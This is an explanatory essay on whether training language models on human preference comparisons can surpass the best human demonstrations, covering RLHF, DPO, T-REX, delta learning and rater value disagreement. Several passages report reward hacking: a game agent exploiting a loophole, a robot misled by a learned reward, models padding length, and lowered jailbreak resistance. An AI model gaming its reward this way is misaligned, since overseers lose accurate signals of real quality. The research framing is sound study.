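# Can training on human preferences surpass the best human examples when people disagree about what is good?

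## Learning from examples and learning from comparisons

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of existing text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model wide knowledge and many styles but does not make it answer questions well consistently. Further training does, and people can contribute to it in two ways. Demonstrators write good answers, called demonstrations, for the model to copy. Raters make preference comparisons, in which they pick the better of two answers to the same prompt.

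Learning from examples and learning from comparisons appear to have different limits. People cannot demonstrate an answer better than the best they can write, but many can recognise one. Training on comparisons might therefore help a model produce better answers than its human examples. When raters disagree because they hold different values, though, it is no longer obvious what counts as better.

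### Copying answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce demonstrations by raising the probability it gives to each token the demonstrator wrote. After a few thousand examples, the model's output takes on the demonstrations' format, phrasing and general structure.

Nothing in this procedure measures quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that it pushes a model to assign probability to every demonstration, including weak ones, and that it treats an invented fact as no worse than an odd synonym. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on Meta's model of that name, reports from practice that even skilled demonstrators write unevenly, and that the model learns their worst writing along with the rest. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception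 that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but one that faithfully copied what people write would assert it about half the time.

A model trained to imitate many people can sometimes outperform all of them, which qualifies the common claim that imitation has a ceiling. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, holds that a model trained to imitate a demonstrator can at best become as good as that demonstrator, and that imitation cannot reach "anything you can only judge." This is roughly right for a single careful demonstrator.

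*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model trained on examples can surpass the best demonstrator, measured by average reward over a set of test inputs. A perfect copy of the whole group cannot, because its score is the average of the group's scores, which never exceeds the highest of them. A model can do better if it always gives its most probable output instead of sampling in proportion to what it saw (engineers call this low-temperature sampling). Suppose every chess player in the data finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise errs in a personal way. A faithful copy also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move finds it nearly every time, because the players choose the best move more often than any particular wrong one. In the paper's experiments, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000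 or up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at low temperature. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating, and the paper attributes the difference to how diverse the data were.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more routes. A model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, provided people write mostly about what they know. It can also combine facts that don't appear together in any single source. In the paper's test of the first route, the cancelling of errors, 100 simulated experts each knew only a fifth of a set of invented facts, and a model trained on their writing correctly answered over 80% of the questions about those facts.

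A model can outperform its demonstrators without learning anything from comparisons, because training on many people's examples can cancel out their individual errors. This works only where the demonstrators' differences are errors. If they disagree about whether assisted dying is wrong, the most common answer just reflects the most common outlook, and the minority would not consider a model better for giving that answer more reliably.

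### Judging answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that comparisons by non-experts could teach an agent to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores in trials with artificial data.

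A comparison covers only the answers the rater saw. To extend it to new ones, developers train a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. The standard link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

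The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. The predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50% when the difference is 0, 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so at a difference of 1 the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B.

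The 73% can arise in two ways. Each rater may choose A about 73% of the time, or 73 raters in 100 may always choose A while the other 27 always choose B. The formula gives the same reward difference of 1 in both cases, so the reward can't be used to determine whether individual raters are unsure or disagree with each other.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The usual recipe begins with SFT, so that the model produces answers worth comparing. Raters then compare its answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. Finally the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards whatever scored well. Left to itself this last step goes wrong, because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from; Ziegler's group expected an unconstrained model to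 drift into incoherence. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r − β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability of an answer under the current model, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that is now 1,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model has about 0.69 subtracted from its reward. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty also discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It slows overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls, but does not rule it out.

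Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the quantity β × log(p / p₀) can serve as the reward. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the language model train directly on the pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with larger steps where the model had the order wrong. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs, whereas RLHF keeps generating and scoring new answers.

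Current practice mixes these methods. In the recipes that Lambert describes, comparisons are one stage among several, and a growing share of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as sums. Many demonstrations now come from other models. The million or so examples behind the SFT stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, were mostly machine-written. Judging whether such a model has surpassed its demonstrators therefore requires knowing whether they were people.

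### Why judging might be easier

The hope that learning from comparisons can surpass the best human examples rests on the generation-verification gap. This is the amount by which the answers a person or model picks out are better than the ones it produces in one attempt. *Llama 2* illustrates this with art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being able to paint. It also conjectures, without a controlled test, that RLHF is why language models can write better than human annotators on some tasks.

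The idea that judging an answer can be easier than producing one is older than language models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to the psychology of memory, where recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and to computer science, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proposes a reason it should matter in training. If the rule for judging answers is simpler than the rule for producing good ones, a reward model can learn the simpler rule from fewer examples, and the language model can then search for answers that satisfy it.

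The gap does not always appear. *The Future of Facts* cites one test in which a model showed no gap on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models generated better than they judged. The first result is plausibly because someone who lacks a fact can neither state it nor recognize it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the idea of a gap to writing with no single right answer, where one must first ask what the verifier is verifying.

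### What it means to exceed the demonstrators

The claim that a model "beats humans" can mean several different things. Imagine ten people who each answer the same hundred questions, and a panel that marks every answer out of ten. The writers' averages run from 5 to 7, with an overall mean of 6. A model that averages 6.5 has beaten the average writer, and one that averages 7.5 has beaten the best writer, which is the standard in the chess study. But the best of the ten answers to each question might average 8.5, well above even the second model. Beating the best answer to each question is the hardest of these standards, and it gets harder as more writers join, because each one adds another chance of an outstanding answer.

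The choice of panel matters as much. If the raters whose comparisons trained the model also judge the result, a win shows that training fitted the model to their preferences. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because training rewards the model for exploiting those raters' quirks. Fresh raters from the same population are a better check on individual quirks, but not on mistakes that lay people share. Experts may catch those mistakes, though their judgments may also reflect the outlook of their profession.

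Agreement between raters and researchers does not show that their shared standard is right. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely, and on a sample of comparisons the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the raters had learned the researchers' standard for a summary. Not knowing whether that standard was right is not very troubling for summaries of Reddit posts, but it would be for advice about abortion.

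### Error, taste and values

Raters often disagree, even over ordinary requests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections in which several raters had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the disputed pairs to identify the causes, and a pair could have more than one. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of them, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%. Whether the model should have complied or refused was a factor in only 4% or 5%, though in one collection raters also often split over which of two refusals was better.

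Three sources of disagreement need separating, because each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes a rater is wrong, as when a tired rater prefers a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. In such cases one answer really is better, and more careful or more expert raters will tend to choose it.

Raters sometimes differ in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Neither user is mistaken, and their preferences don't conflict, because a model can write long answers for the first and short ones for the second.

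Raters sometimes also differ in values. Suppose two people read an answer about whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life. Both understand the facts and read carefully, but one thinks the answer wise and the other thinks it wrong. Giving each rater the version they prefer can settle a dispute over length, but not this one, because each also has a view about how other people should act. Adding more raters won't reveal the mistake either, because there may be none that both sides would accept as one. A question is contested when raters disagree in this way, and their dispute extends to what "better" means. The same answer from a model can therefore surpass its demonstrators' answers under one set of values and fall short of them under another.

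The causes of disagreement are hard to separate in practice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity and differing interpretation alongside plural values as reasons why raters diverge. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some recorded preferences are not real preferences. People asked about something they have never considered will often answer anyway, and may answer differently a week later. Others interpret the same word differently. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. When Ghafouri's group removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. It is therefore worth checking that raters' views hold steady over time and across wordings before treating a split as a clash of values.

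### Whose approval sets the reward

Even if the split is real, a developer still has to decide what the reward represents. It could represent the preferences of a single outlook, such as that of a party, a moral school or a company. It could also be a consensus reward, which is high only for answers that are acceptable to people with differing outlooks.

Take a couple who ask whether to lend money to a brother who has wasted two earlier loans. Some raters put family loyalty first and others put personal responsibility first. Their marks out of ten might look like this:

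| Answer | Loyalty first | Responsibility first | Average | Lower mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend him the money | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Refuse | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Pay one month's rent straight to his landlord | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A single tendency picks the first answer or the second, depending on whose tendency it is. A consensus reward, which here is the lower of the two marks, picks the third. Averaging the marks picks the first, so it differs from consensus. Pooling everyone's comparisons in one reward model differs from both and is closer to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their average position in the voters' rankings.

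Neither reward is neutral. If a reward follows a single tendency, people who reject that tendency have no reason to think its higher-scoring answers are better. Under a consensus reward, an answer fails if people with any one of the included outlooks reject it, even if it is true, and somebody has to decide which outlooks to include.

Published RLHF work seldom states what raters' judgements are meant to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, give evidence about some fact (including what a community believes), or decide with authority as representatives of the public. The OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was unusually open about giving its raters the first role. The researchers wrote, "We are aligning to our preferences", and counted it against prospective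 raters if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. An Anthropic team in the same year instead let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne objects to vague instructions generally, because raters who don't know whether to report company policy, public opinion or their own conscience will give a mixture of all three, and the reward model will learn that mixture.

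## Early cases: games, summaries and chat answers

In a computer game, the score determines which play is better, so nobody has to decide whose approval sets the standard. Games therefore gave researchers an unusually clean test of whether a learner given only comparisons between examples can surpass all of them. Researchers also tried the idea on summaries and chat answers, where raters' judgments replaced the score and it was harder to tell whom the models had surpassed.

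### Ranked play in video games

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older family of methods, looks for a reward under which a demonstrator's behaviour would be close to the best possible. An agent trained on that reward tends to play about as well as the demonstrator, because the reward treats the demonstrator's mistakes as part of the goal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, proposed T-REX, which instead takes demonstrations (recordings of play) ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the ranking.

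First, a neural network takes frames of the game as input and assigns them a reward. The rewards in a recording add up to a predicted total, and training with the Bradley-Terry formula adjusts the network until better recordings get higher totals. Twelve recordings yield only 66 pairs, so the researchers cut them into short clips and trained on 6,000 pairs of clips. They also masked the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network could not use them. Second, an agent plays the game for 50 million frames and learns to maximise the predicted reward.

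Suppose three players of Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks, clear 5, 10 and 20 bricks. A reward chosen to justify the third player's game has to make stopping at 20 look nearly ideal. If the reward is instead chosen to explain the ranking of the three games, it has to rise with the number of bricks cleared, and nothing in the ranking makes it stop rising at 20. The ranking also rules out some useless rewards, such as one that is zero in every situation. That reward makes any play count as optimal, but it can't explain why one game ranks above another.

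In the main experiment, T-REX learned from demonstrations by programs that had only partly learned to play, ranked by their true scores. The T-REX agent's average score beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, and more than doubled it in four. The agent scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but it scored 0 in Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze and where the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures are for the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method usually performs.

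Beating the best demonstration is hard only if the demonstrations are good, and these were poor. In Beam Rider, the agent scored 3,336 points, while the best demonstration scored 1,332. An earlier system by Ibarz and colleagues had learned the same game from demonstrations that scored as high as 19,844. That system also used about 3,400 comparisons during training, but it surpassed its best demonstration in only three of nine games.

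Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on recordings of human novices, again ranked by score. It surpassed the best recording in three of five games.

| Game | Best novice recording | T-REX agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

Both failures were in games that, like Hero, require a player to navigate a maze while balancing several aims.

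Neither experiment needed a human judge. For a version with human judges, the researchers showed crowdworkers pairs of the programs' recordings and took the most common of six verdicts on each pair. These verdicts matched the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and the agent still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed completely in Enduro, a racing game where the crowdworkers' verdicts were least accurate and where rankings by score had worked well. Raters who are often wrong can therefore still teach an agent to surpass its examples, but not reliably.

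In Q*bert, the agent scored over 32,000, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. This success is less impressive than it looks because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, so the agent seems to have found the trick without having learned much about what the demonstrators were trying to do.

### Rankings without raters

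The same group soon found a way to avoid the work of ranking recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, which trains an agent to copy unranked demonstrations and then makes the copy act at random part of the time. In the Atari games, the share of random moves ranged from 2% to 100%. More random moves generally mean worse play, so D-REX can rank the recordings by the amount of noise without anyone watching them. The rest of the procedure is the same as in T-REX.

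D-REX was tested on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, and it beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. Its average gain over the best demonstration across the Atari games was 39%, excluding Q*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole. The demonstrators were again partly trained programs. Plain copying of the same demonstrations usually did about as well as their average, which suggests that the gains came from the contrast between better and worse play, whether or not a person had judged it. But comparisons were not always necessary. For one of the robots, a method that imitates without any ranking beat the best demonstration by more than D-REX did.

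The paper also proves a condition under which an agent is certain to surpass its demonstrators' average:

best possible score − demonstrators' average score > g + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error the learned reward makes about any situation, and g measures how far the agent's behaviour is from a perfect player's. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ = 0.99 and a perfect player earns 1 point at every step, the best possible discounted score is 100. If g is negligible and the reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the right-hand side is 2, so the guarantee covers demonstrators who average below 98. If the reward can be wrong by 0.1, the right-hand side is 20 and the guarantee covers only demonstrators who average below 80. Better demonstrators are harder to surpass because the learned reward has to be more accurate.

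An agent may succeed without meeting this condition, and nobody can check whether it holds without knowing the true reward. The condition also concerns the average demonstration, whereas the experiments used the harder standard of the best one.

Comparisons are informative partly because each one rules out the candidate rewards that would have ordered the pair wrongly. In an idealised case where each comparison halves the remaining candidates, seven comparisons eliminate more than 99% of the original candidates, but real comparisons are less independent than this.

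Later work co-written by Daniel Brown, the first author of both studies, made the games results look more fragile. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained rewards on about 52,000 error-free comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The rewards ordered 93% to 98% of new pairs correctly, but agents trained on them succeeded in only 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for agents trained on the true reward. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the examples approached from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth, and the robot moved it behind the person's head. T-REX relies on a reward that keeps rising beyond the best example, and this task shows that such a reward can lead an agent away from the goal.

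Agents can also surpass expert demonstrations without rankings. Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, achieved this in Atari games and simulated robot tasks by rewarding the agent for exploring unfamiliar situations.

### Summaries of forum posts

The 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon's group at OpenAI replaced the game score with human judgement. The group used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, or TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Some models learned only to imitate these summaries. The group trained others further with RLHF, using comparisons from about 80 contractors whom the researchers had briefed closely on what makes a good summary. Raters then compared each model's summary of a new post with the one the post's writer had supplied.

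OpenAI's own account, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that raters preferred the RLHF models' summaries to those written by humans. An RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, also outperformed an SFT model with 12 billion. On this task, training on comparisons therefore helped more than a ninefold increase in size.

Part of the gain came from length, because raters tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. Raters chose a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human ones 70% of the time, or 65% after controlling for length. Since 50% would be a tie, length accounts for about a quarter of the margin.

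The human summaries used for comparison were not strong. Forum users had written them for their own posts, probably without much care and without knowing they would be used as a standard. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) calls reference summaries of this kind "usually noisy". OpenAI concedes that the summaries were not of the highest possible quality and that its models had probably not reached human level. Raters gave the models' summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time.

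The 65% therefore shows that the model beat a typical forum user, which is the weakest standard for surpassing humans. The model may also have matched much better writers, since the summaries that raters liked best had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human summaries. But that prediction came from the reward model used to train the summarization model, so it probably overstates the summaries' quality.

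The study also leaves open how much of the gain came from using comparisons rather than from more careful human input. The SFT models had copied casual summaries, while the RLHF models also learned from the judgments of carefully briefed raters. A fairer test would have spent the same money on excellent summaries for an SFT model to copy, but OpenAI says it did not run one because of the cost. The result therefore shows that training on good comparisons improves on imitating mediocre examples, but not whether it improves on imitating good ones.

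The models learned more than Reddit's conventions. Without further training on news, the 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote news summaries that raters scored higher than the human reference summaries, once the scores were adjusted for length.

Other human summaries proved harder to beat. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human ones only 35% of the time. A model trained on summaries revised to follow people's written criticism won 51% of the time, give or take 5 points, with only 100 pieces of criticism. The two studies used different models and human summaries, so the 35% doesn't contradict the earlier 65%, but it does show how much such figures depend on which human summaries are used for comparison. The improved model also learned by SFT, so copying can match human writing when the examples are better than people's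 first attempts.

OpenAI's researchers could decide fairly easily what makes a good summary, and they then trained a model to meet that standard. But for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, the company thought researchers' judgements were probably not a suitable standard and recommended hiring raters from the groups that the technology would affect.

### Professional writers and chat answers

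In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic tested its chat models against stronger writers. It hired freelancers with good records and asked them to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the writer's final reply from each conversation and had two models each write 17 replies in its place. To measure typical output, they used each model's middle-ranked reply, as scored by their reward model. Crowdworkers then compared the replies.

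They chose a model trained to be both helpful and harmless over the writers 56% of the time, and a model trained only to be helpful 51% of the time. The paper calls the models and the writers roughly comparable. These figures pool all the writers, so they don't show whether either model could beat the best writer, let alone the best of several writers' replies to the same message.

The paper gives several reasons for caution. The writers had invented the users' messages as well as the replies. Many of the messages were "softball questions" that models handle easily, and few resembled requests whose answers would have much practical value. The judges came from the company's regular pool of crowdworkers, whose comparisons had trained the models.

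One of the questions was where the word "gaol" comes from. The model's answer was fluent but contained small mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. According to the paper, once errors become that subtle, raters stop penalising them, so training stops discouraging them. Raters can therefore judge a model to be as good as professional writers even when it is less accurate, and more comparisons from the same raters would not fix this.

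### Llama 2's argument for comparisons

By 2023 researchers had turned these results into a general argument. According to *Llama 2*, a model that learns only from demonstrations can't write better than the most skilled demonstrators. Raters are "arguably" more consistent at comparing two answers than at writing their own. During training the model may also produce kinds of answers that even the best demonstrators would not have thought of, but that raters can still recognise as good.

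Meta acted on this view by stopping its collection of demonstrations at 27,540 and gathering more than 1.4 million comparisons. In one use of these comparisons, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and Meta trained it to reproduce the one the reward model scored highest. As in T-REX, the learner generates its own attempts and the reward identifies the good ones. Later experiments found gains even when both answers in each training pair came from weak models.

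The researchers tested less of their argument than the report's confident tone suggests. They checked 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those people had written. This was a reason to spend more on comparisons, but it also means imitation had already brought the model close to the human writers' level before RLHF began.

The report measures only half of the consistency claim. When three raters independently compared the same chat answers for helpfulness, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest when the two models were about equally good, which is when finer judgement matters most. The report gives no matching figure for how much demonstrators vary, so we can't compare the two.

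There is better evidence that RLHF removed bad answers. With successive rounds of training, the worst answers gradually disappeared and the whole distribution of scores moved up. But the scores came from reward models, and the training was designed to raise those scores. Human raters compared the finished 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT and found them roughly level, with the model winning 36% of the comparisons and tying 31.5%. The report doesn't describe a similar comparison between the finished model and its demonstrators, so its conjecture about RLHF remains untested.

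The claim that imitation caps a model at its demonstrators' level was also too strong. The D-REX paper had already noted that a copy can slightly outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are random. Zhang and colleagues later showed in chess experiments that the gain can be large, but they say they have no evidence that cancelling out errors produces new abstract reasoning. A weaker version of the cap is therefore still plausible. Imitation can give a model the most reliable version of what its demonstrators already do, but it offers no obvious way to reach a kind of answer that none of them would write.

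## Improving a model with pairs of weak answers

OpenAI's summarisation study could not separate the effect of comparisons from the effect of more careful human input. A cleaner test uses answers that are all worse than what the model can already write. Training the model to copy them should make it worse. If the model instead improves when trained on which of two weak answers is better, the improvement has to come from the comparison.

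Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran this test. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. Their hypothesis is that some naturally occurring pairs meet two conditions:

1. The preferred answer is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it makes the model worse or at best does not help.
2. Preference training on the pair lifts the model above the quality of the preferred answer.

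Because the model starts at or above that quality, any real improvement satisfies the second condition.

### Weak answers and a stronger model

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers that various language models wrote and GPT-4 scored. The researchers removed the answers of every model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. They then trained that model and a related one with 8 billion parameters on the remaining answers. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge.

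| Training | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the 8B model to copy the preferred answers lowered its score by 7.8 points, while training it to prefer those answers to even weaker ones raised its score by 0.6. Although the answers were weak, a strong judge, GPT-4, provided the scores that determined which answer in each pair was better.

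A second experiment used no judge. The 8B and 3B models answered the same 50,000 prompts, and the researchers always labelled the 8B model's answer as better, so the preferred answers were never better than the 8B model's own. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. Reversing every pair lowered it to 63.2, so the gain depended on which answer was labelled better. A gain of 0.4 points would be weak evidence on its own, but larger experiments showed the same pattern.

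### Three headings over two

The clearest illustration is a toy experiment in which the better answer is simply the one with more bold section headings. Before training, the 3B model's answers averaged 5.9 headings.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
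| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

When the model copied answers with three headings, it wrote fewer headings than before. When it learned to prefer three headings to two, it wrote almost 14 times as many, although no answer in the training pairs had more than three. In the last two rows, DPO barely changed the number of headings when both answers in a pair had the same number, and reduced it when the preference was reversed.

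Comparisons can thus train a model to move in a direction past every example it has seen, but they don't show where to stop. DPO's objective depends on how much the model favours the three-heading answer over the two-heading one, and it has no term for stopping at three. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. By the experiment's definition of quality, this was a great success, but nobody would want to read the result. The ranked game recordings had the same strength and weakness, since the reward learned from them kept rising beyond the best play.

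### Matching a recipe that used strong models

Geng and colleagues then tried weak pairs in a realistic setting. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts, many from models with 70 billion or more parameters, and scored them with GPT-4o, which cost roughly $10,000. Geng's group kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the answers. They labeled every answer from Qwen 2.5 3B, a small Alibaba model, as preferred and every answer from the 1.5B version as rejected, based only on model size.

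| Model | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model (8B) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred answers | 57.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which wrote the rejected answers | 45.8 |
| Starting model after DPO on the weak pairs | 63.4 |
| Starting model after DPO on Tülu 3's pairs | 63.0 |

The weak pairs worked about as well as the expensive ones. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B Qwen models raised the starting model's score to 59.3, although the preferred answers came from a model that scored 11.4 points lower than the starting model.

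MATH, a test of competition problems, is an important exception to the averages. There the teacher, the 3B Qwen model, was much better than the starting model, scoring 63.1 to its 31.2. Training raised the starting model to 42.6, still well below its teacher. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the starting model rose from 76.0 to 83.4 and surpassed its teacher's 77.7. The starting model had also learned from strong answers at its earlier SFT stage, so the weak pairs may partly have drawn out abilities it already had.

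Model size was a good substitute for a judge. Choosing the larger model's answer matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's choices instead gave a slightly lower average of 62.9. To find out how large the difference in quality between answers needs to be, the researchers built 21 sets of pairs from seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the models' answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

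Two of the 21 sets made the starting model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model, while the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one set and the 14B model in the other. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected answers, discouraged good behaviour here because the rejected answers were much better than the starting model's own.

Another risk is that a model can learn any difference between the answers in a pair, including ones nobody meant to reward. After training on the best weak pairs, the model's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, so some of the harm may come from the prompts both sets share. But the 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, and the researchers think the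 trained model learned this difference from the pairs too.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in logistic regression, a simple method for sorting items into two classes. Each classifier in their setup is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and it sorts items by which side of the plane perpendicular to the arrow they fall on. One arrow represents the correct classifier, and any other classifier's error rate is the angle between its arrow and the correct one, divided by 180 degrees.

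If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, their arrows are 36, 54 and 72 degrees from the truth, respectively. The proof has three main steps.

1. **Subtract the teachers.** Preferring the stronger teacher's labels to the weaker teacher's moves the student's arrow, on average, in the direction of the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker one's.
2. **Find the useful part.** If both teachers' arrows have length 1, the stronger one extends 0.59 along the true direction and the weaker one 0.31. The difference is 0.28. It is positive whenever the stronger teacher is more accurate, however bad both teachers are.
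3. **Deal with the errors.** Each arrow also has a sideways part, which represents the teacher's errors. Errors that both teachers make to the same degree cancel in the subtraction. The rest remain, and they can prevent the student from improving if they line up with its own errors. In a space with many dimensions this is unlikely, because two random directions are almost always close to a right angle.

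The student can improve if

(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ × n

Here a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with the truth. The term n measures how much the teachers' remaining errors line up with the student's. In the example, the left-hand side is about 0.10, and n is usually tiny when there are many dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

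The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. If all the errors in the example are at right angles to one another, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. If training goes on too long, the student's arrow ends up pointing in the same direction as the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, worse than either teacher. The method works much better when the teachers share errors. If their errors all pointed in the same direction, most would cancel, and the student could reach about 87%. Two models from one family may well share many errors, which could help explain why the language experiments worked so well.

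The proof assumes one true arrow, and most of the benchmarks likewise have answer keys. On a contested question, people with different values would draw different arrows, and moving towards one could mean moving away from another. Model size would also be a poor guide to which answer is better. A larger model is more likely to get a sum right, but that is no reason to adopt its view of assisted dying. A political party could still supply consistent comparisons, and training on them might produce answers that its members like better than any they could write. But the headings experiment suggests that if members prefer a mildly partisan answer to a neutral one, training could push the model towards answers more partisan than any of them would endorse.

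### What makes a pair informative

Later studies examined which differences within a pair matter. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, to prefer a 7B model's maths solutions to a 3B model's. This helped about as much as training on pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, where a checker had confirmed that the preferred solution was right and the rejected one wrong. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made the 8B model worse, as Geng's hypothesis predicts.

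Lee and colleagues distinguish the gap in ability between the two models that write the answers from the gap in quality between the answers in a pair. To widen the gap in ability, they kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected answers and took the preferred answers from models with up to 49 billion parameters. As this gap widened, results in maths barely changed, but results in science and coding, which the training problems did not cover, improved steadily.

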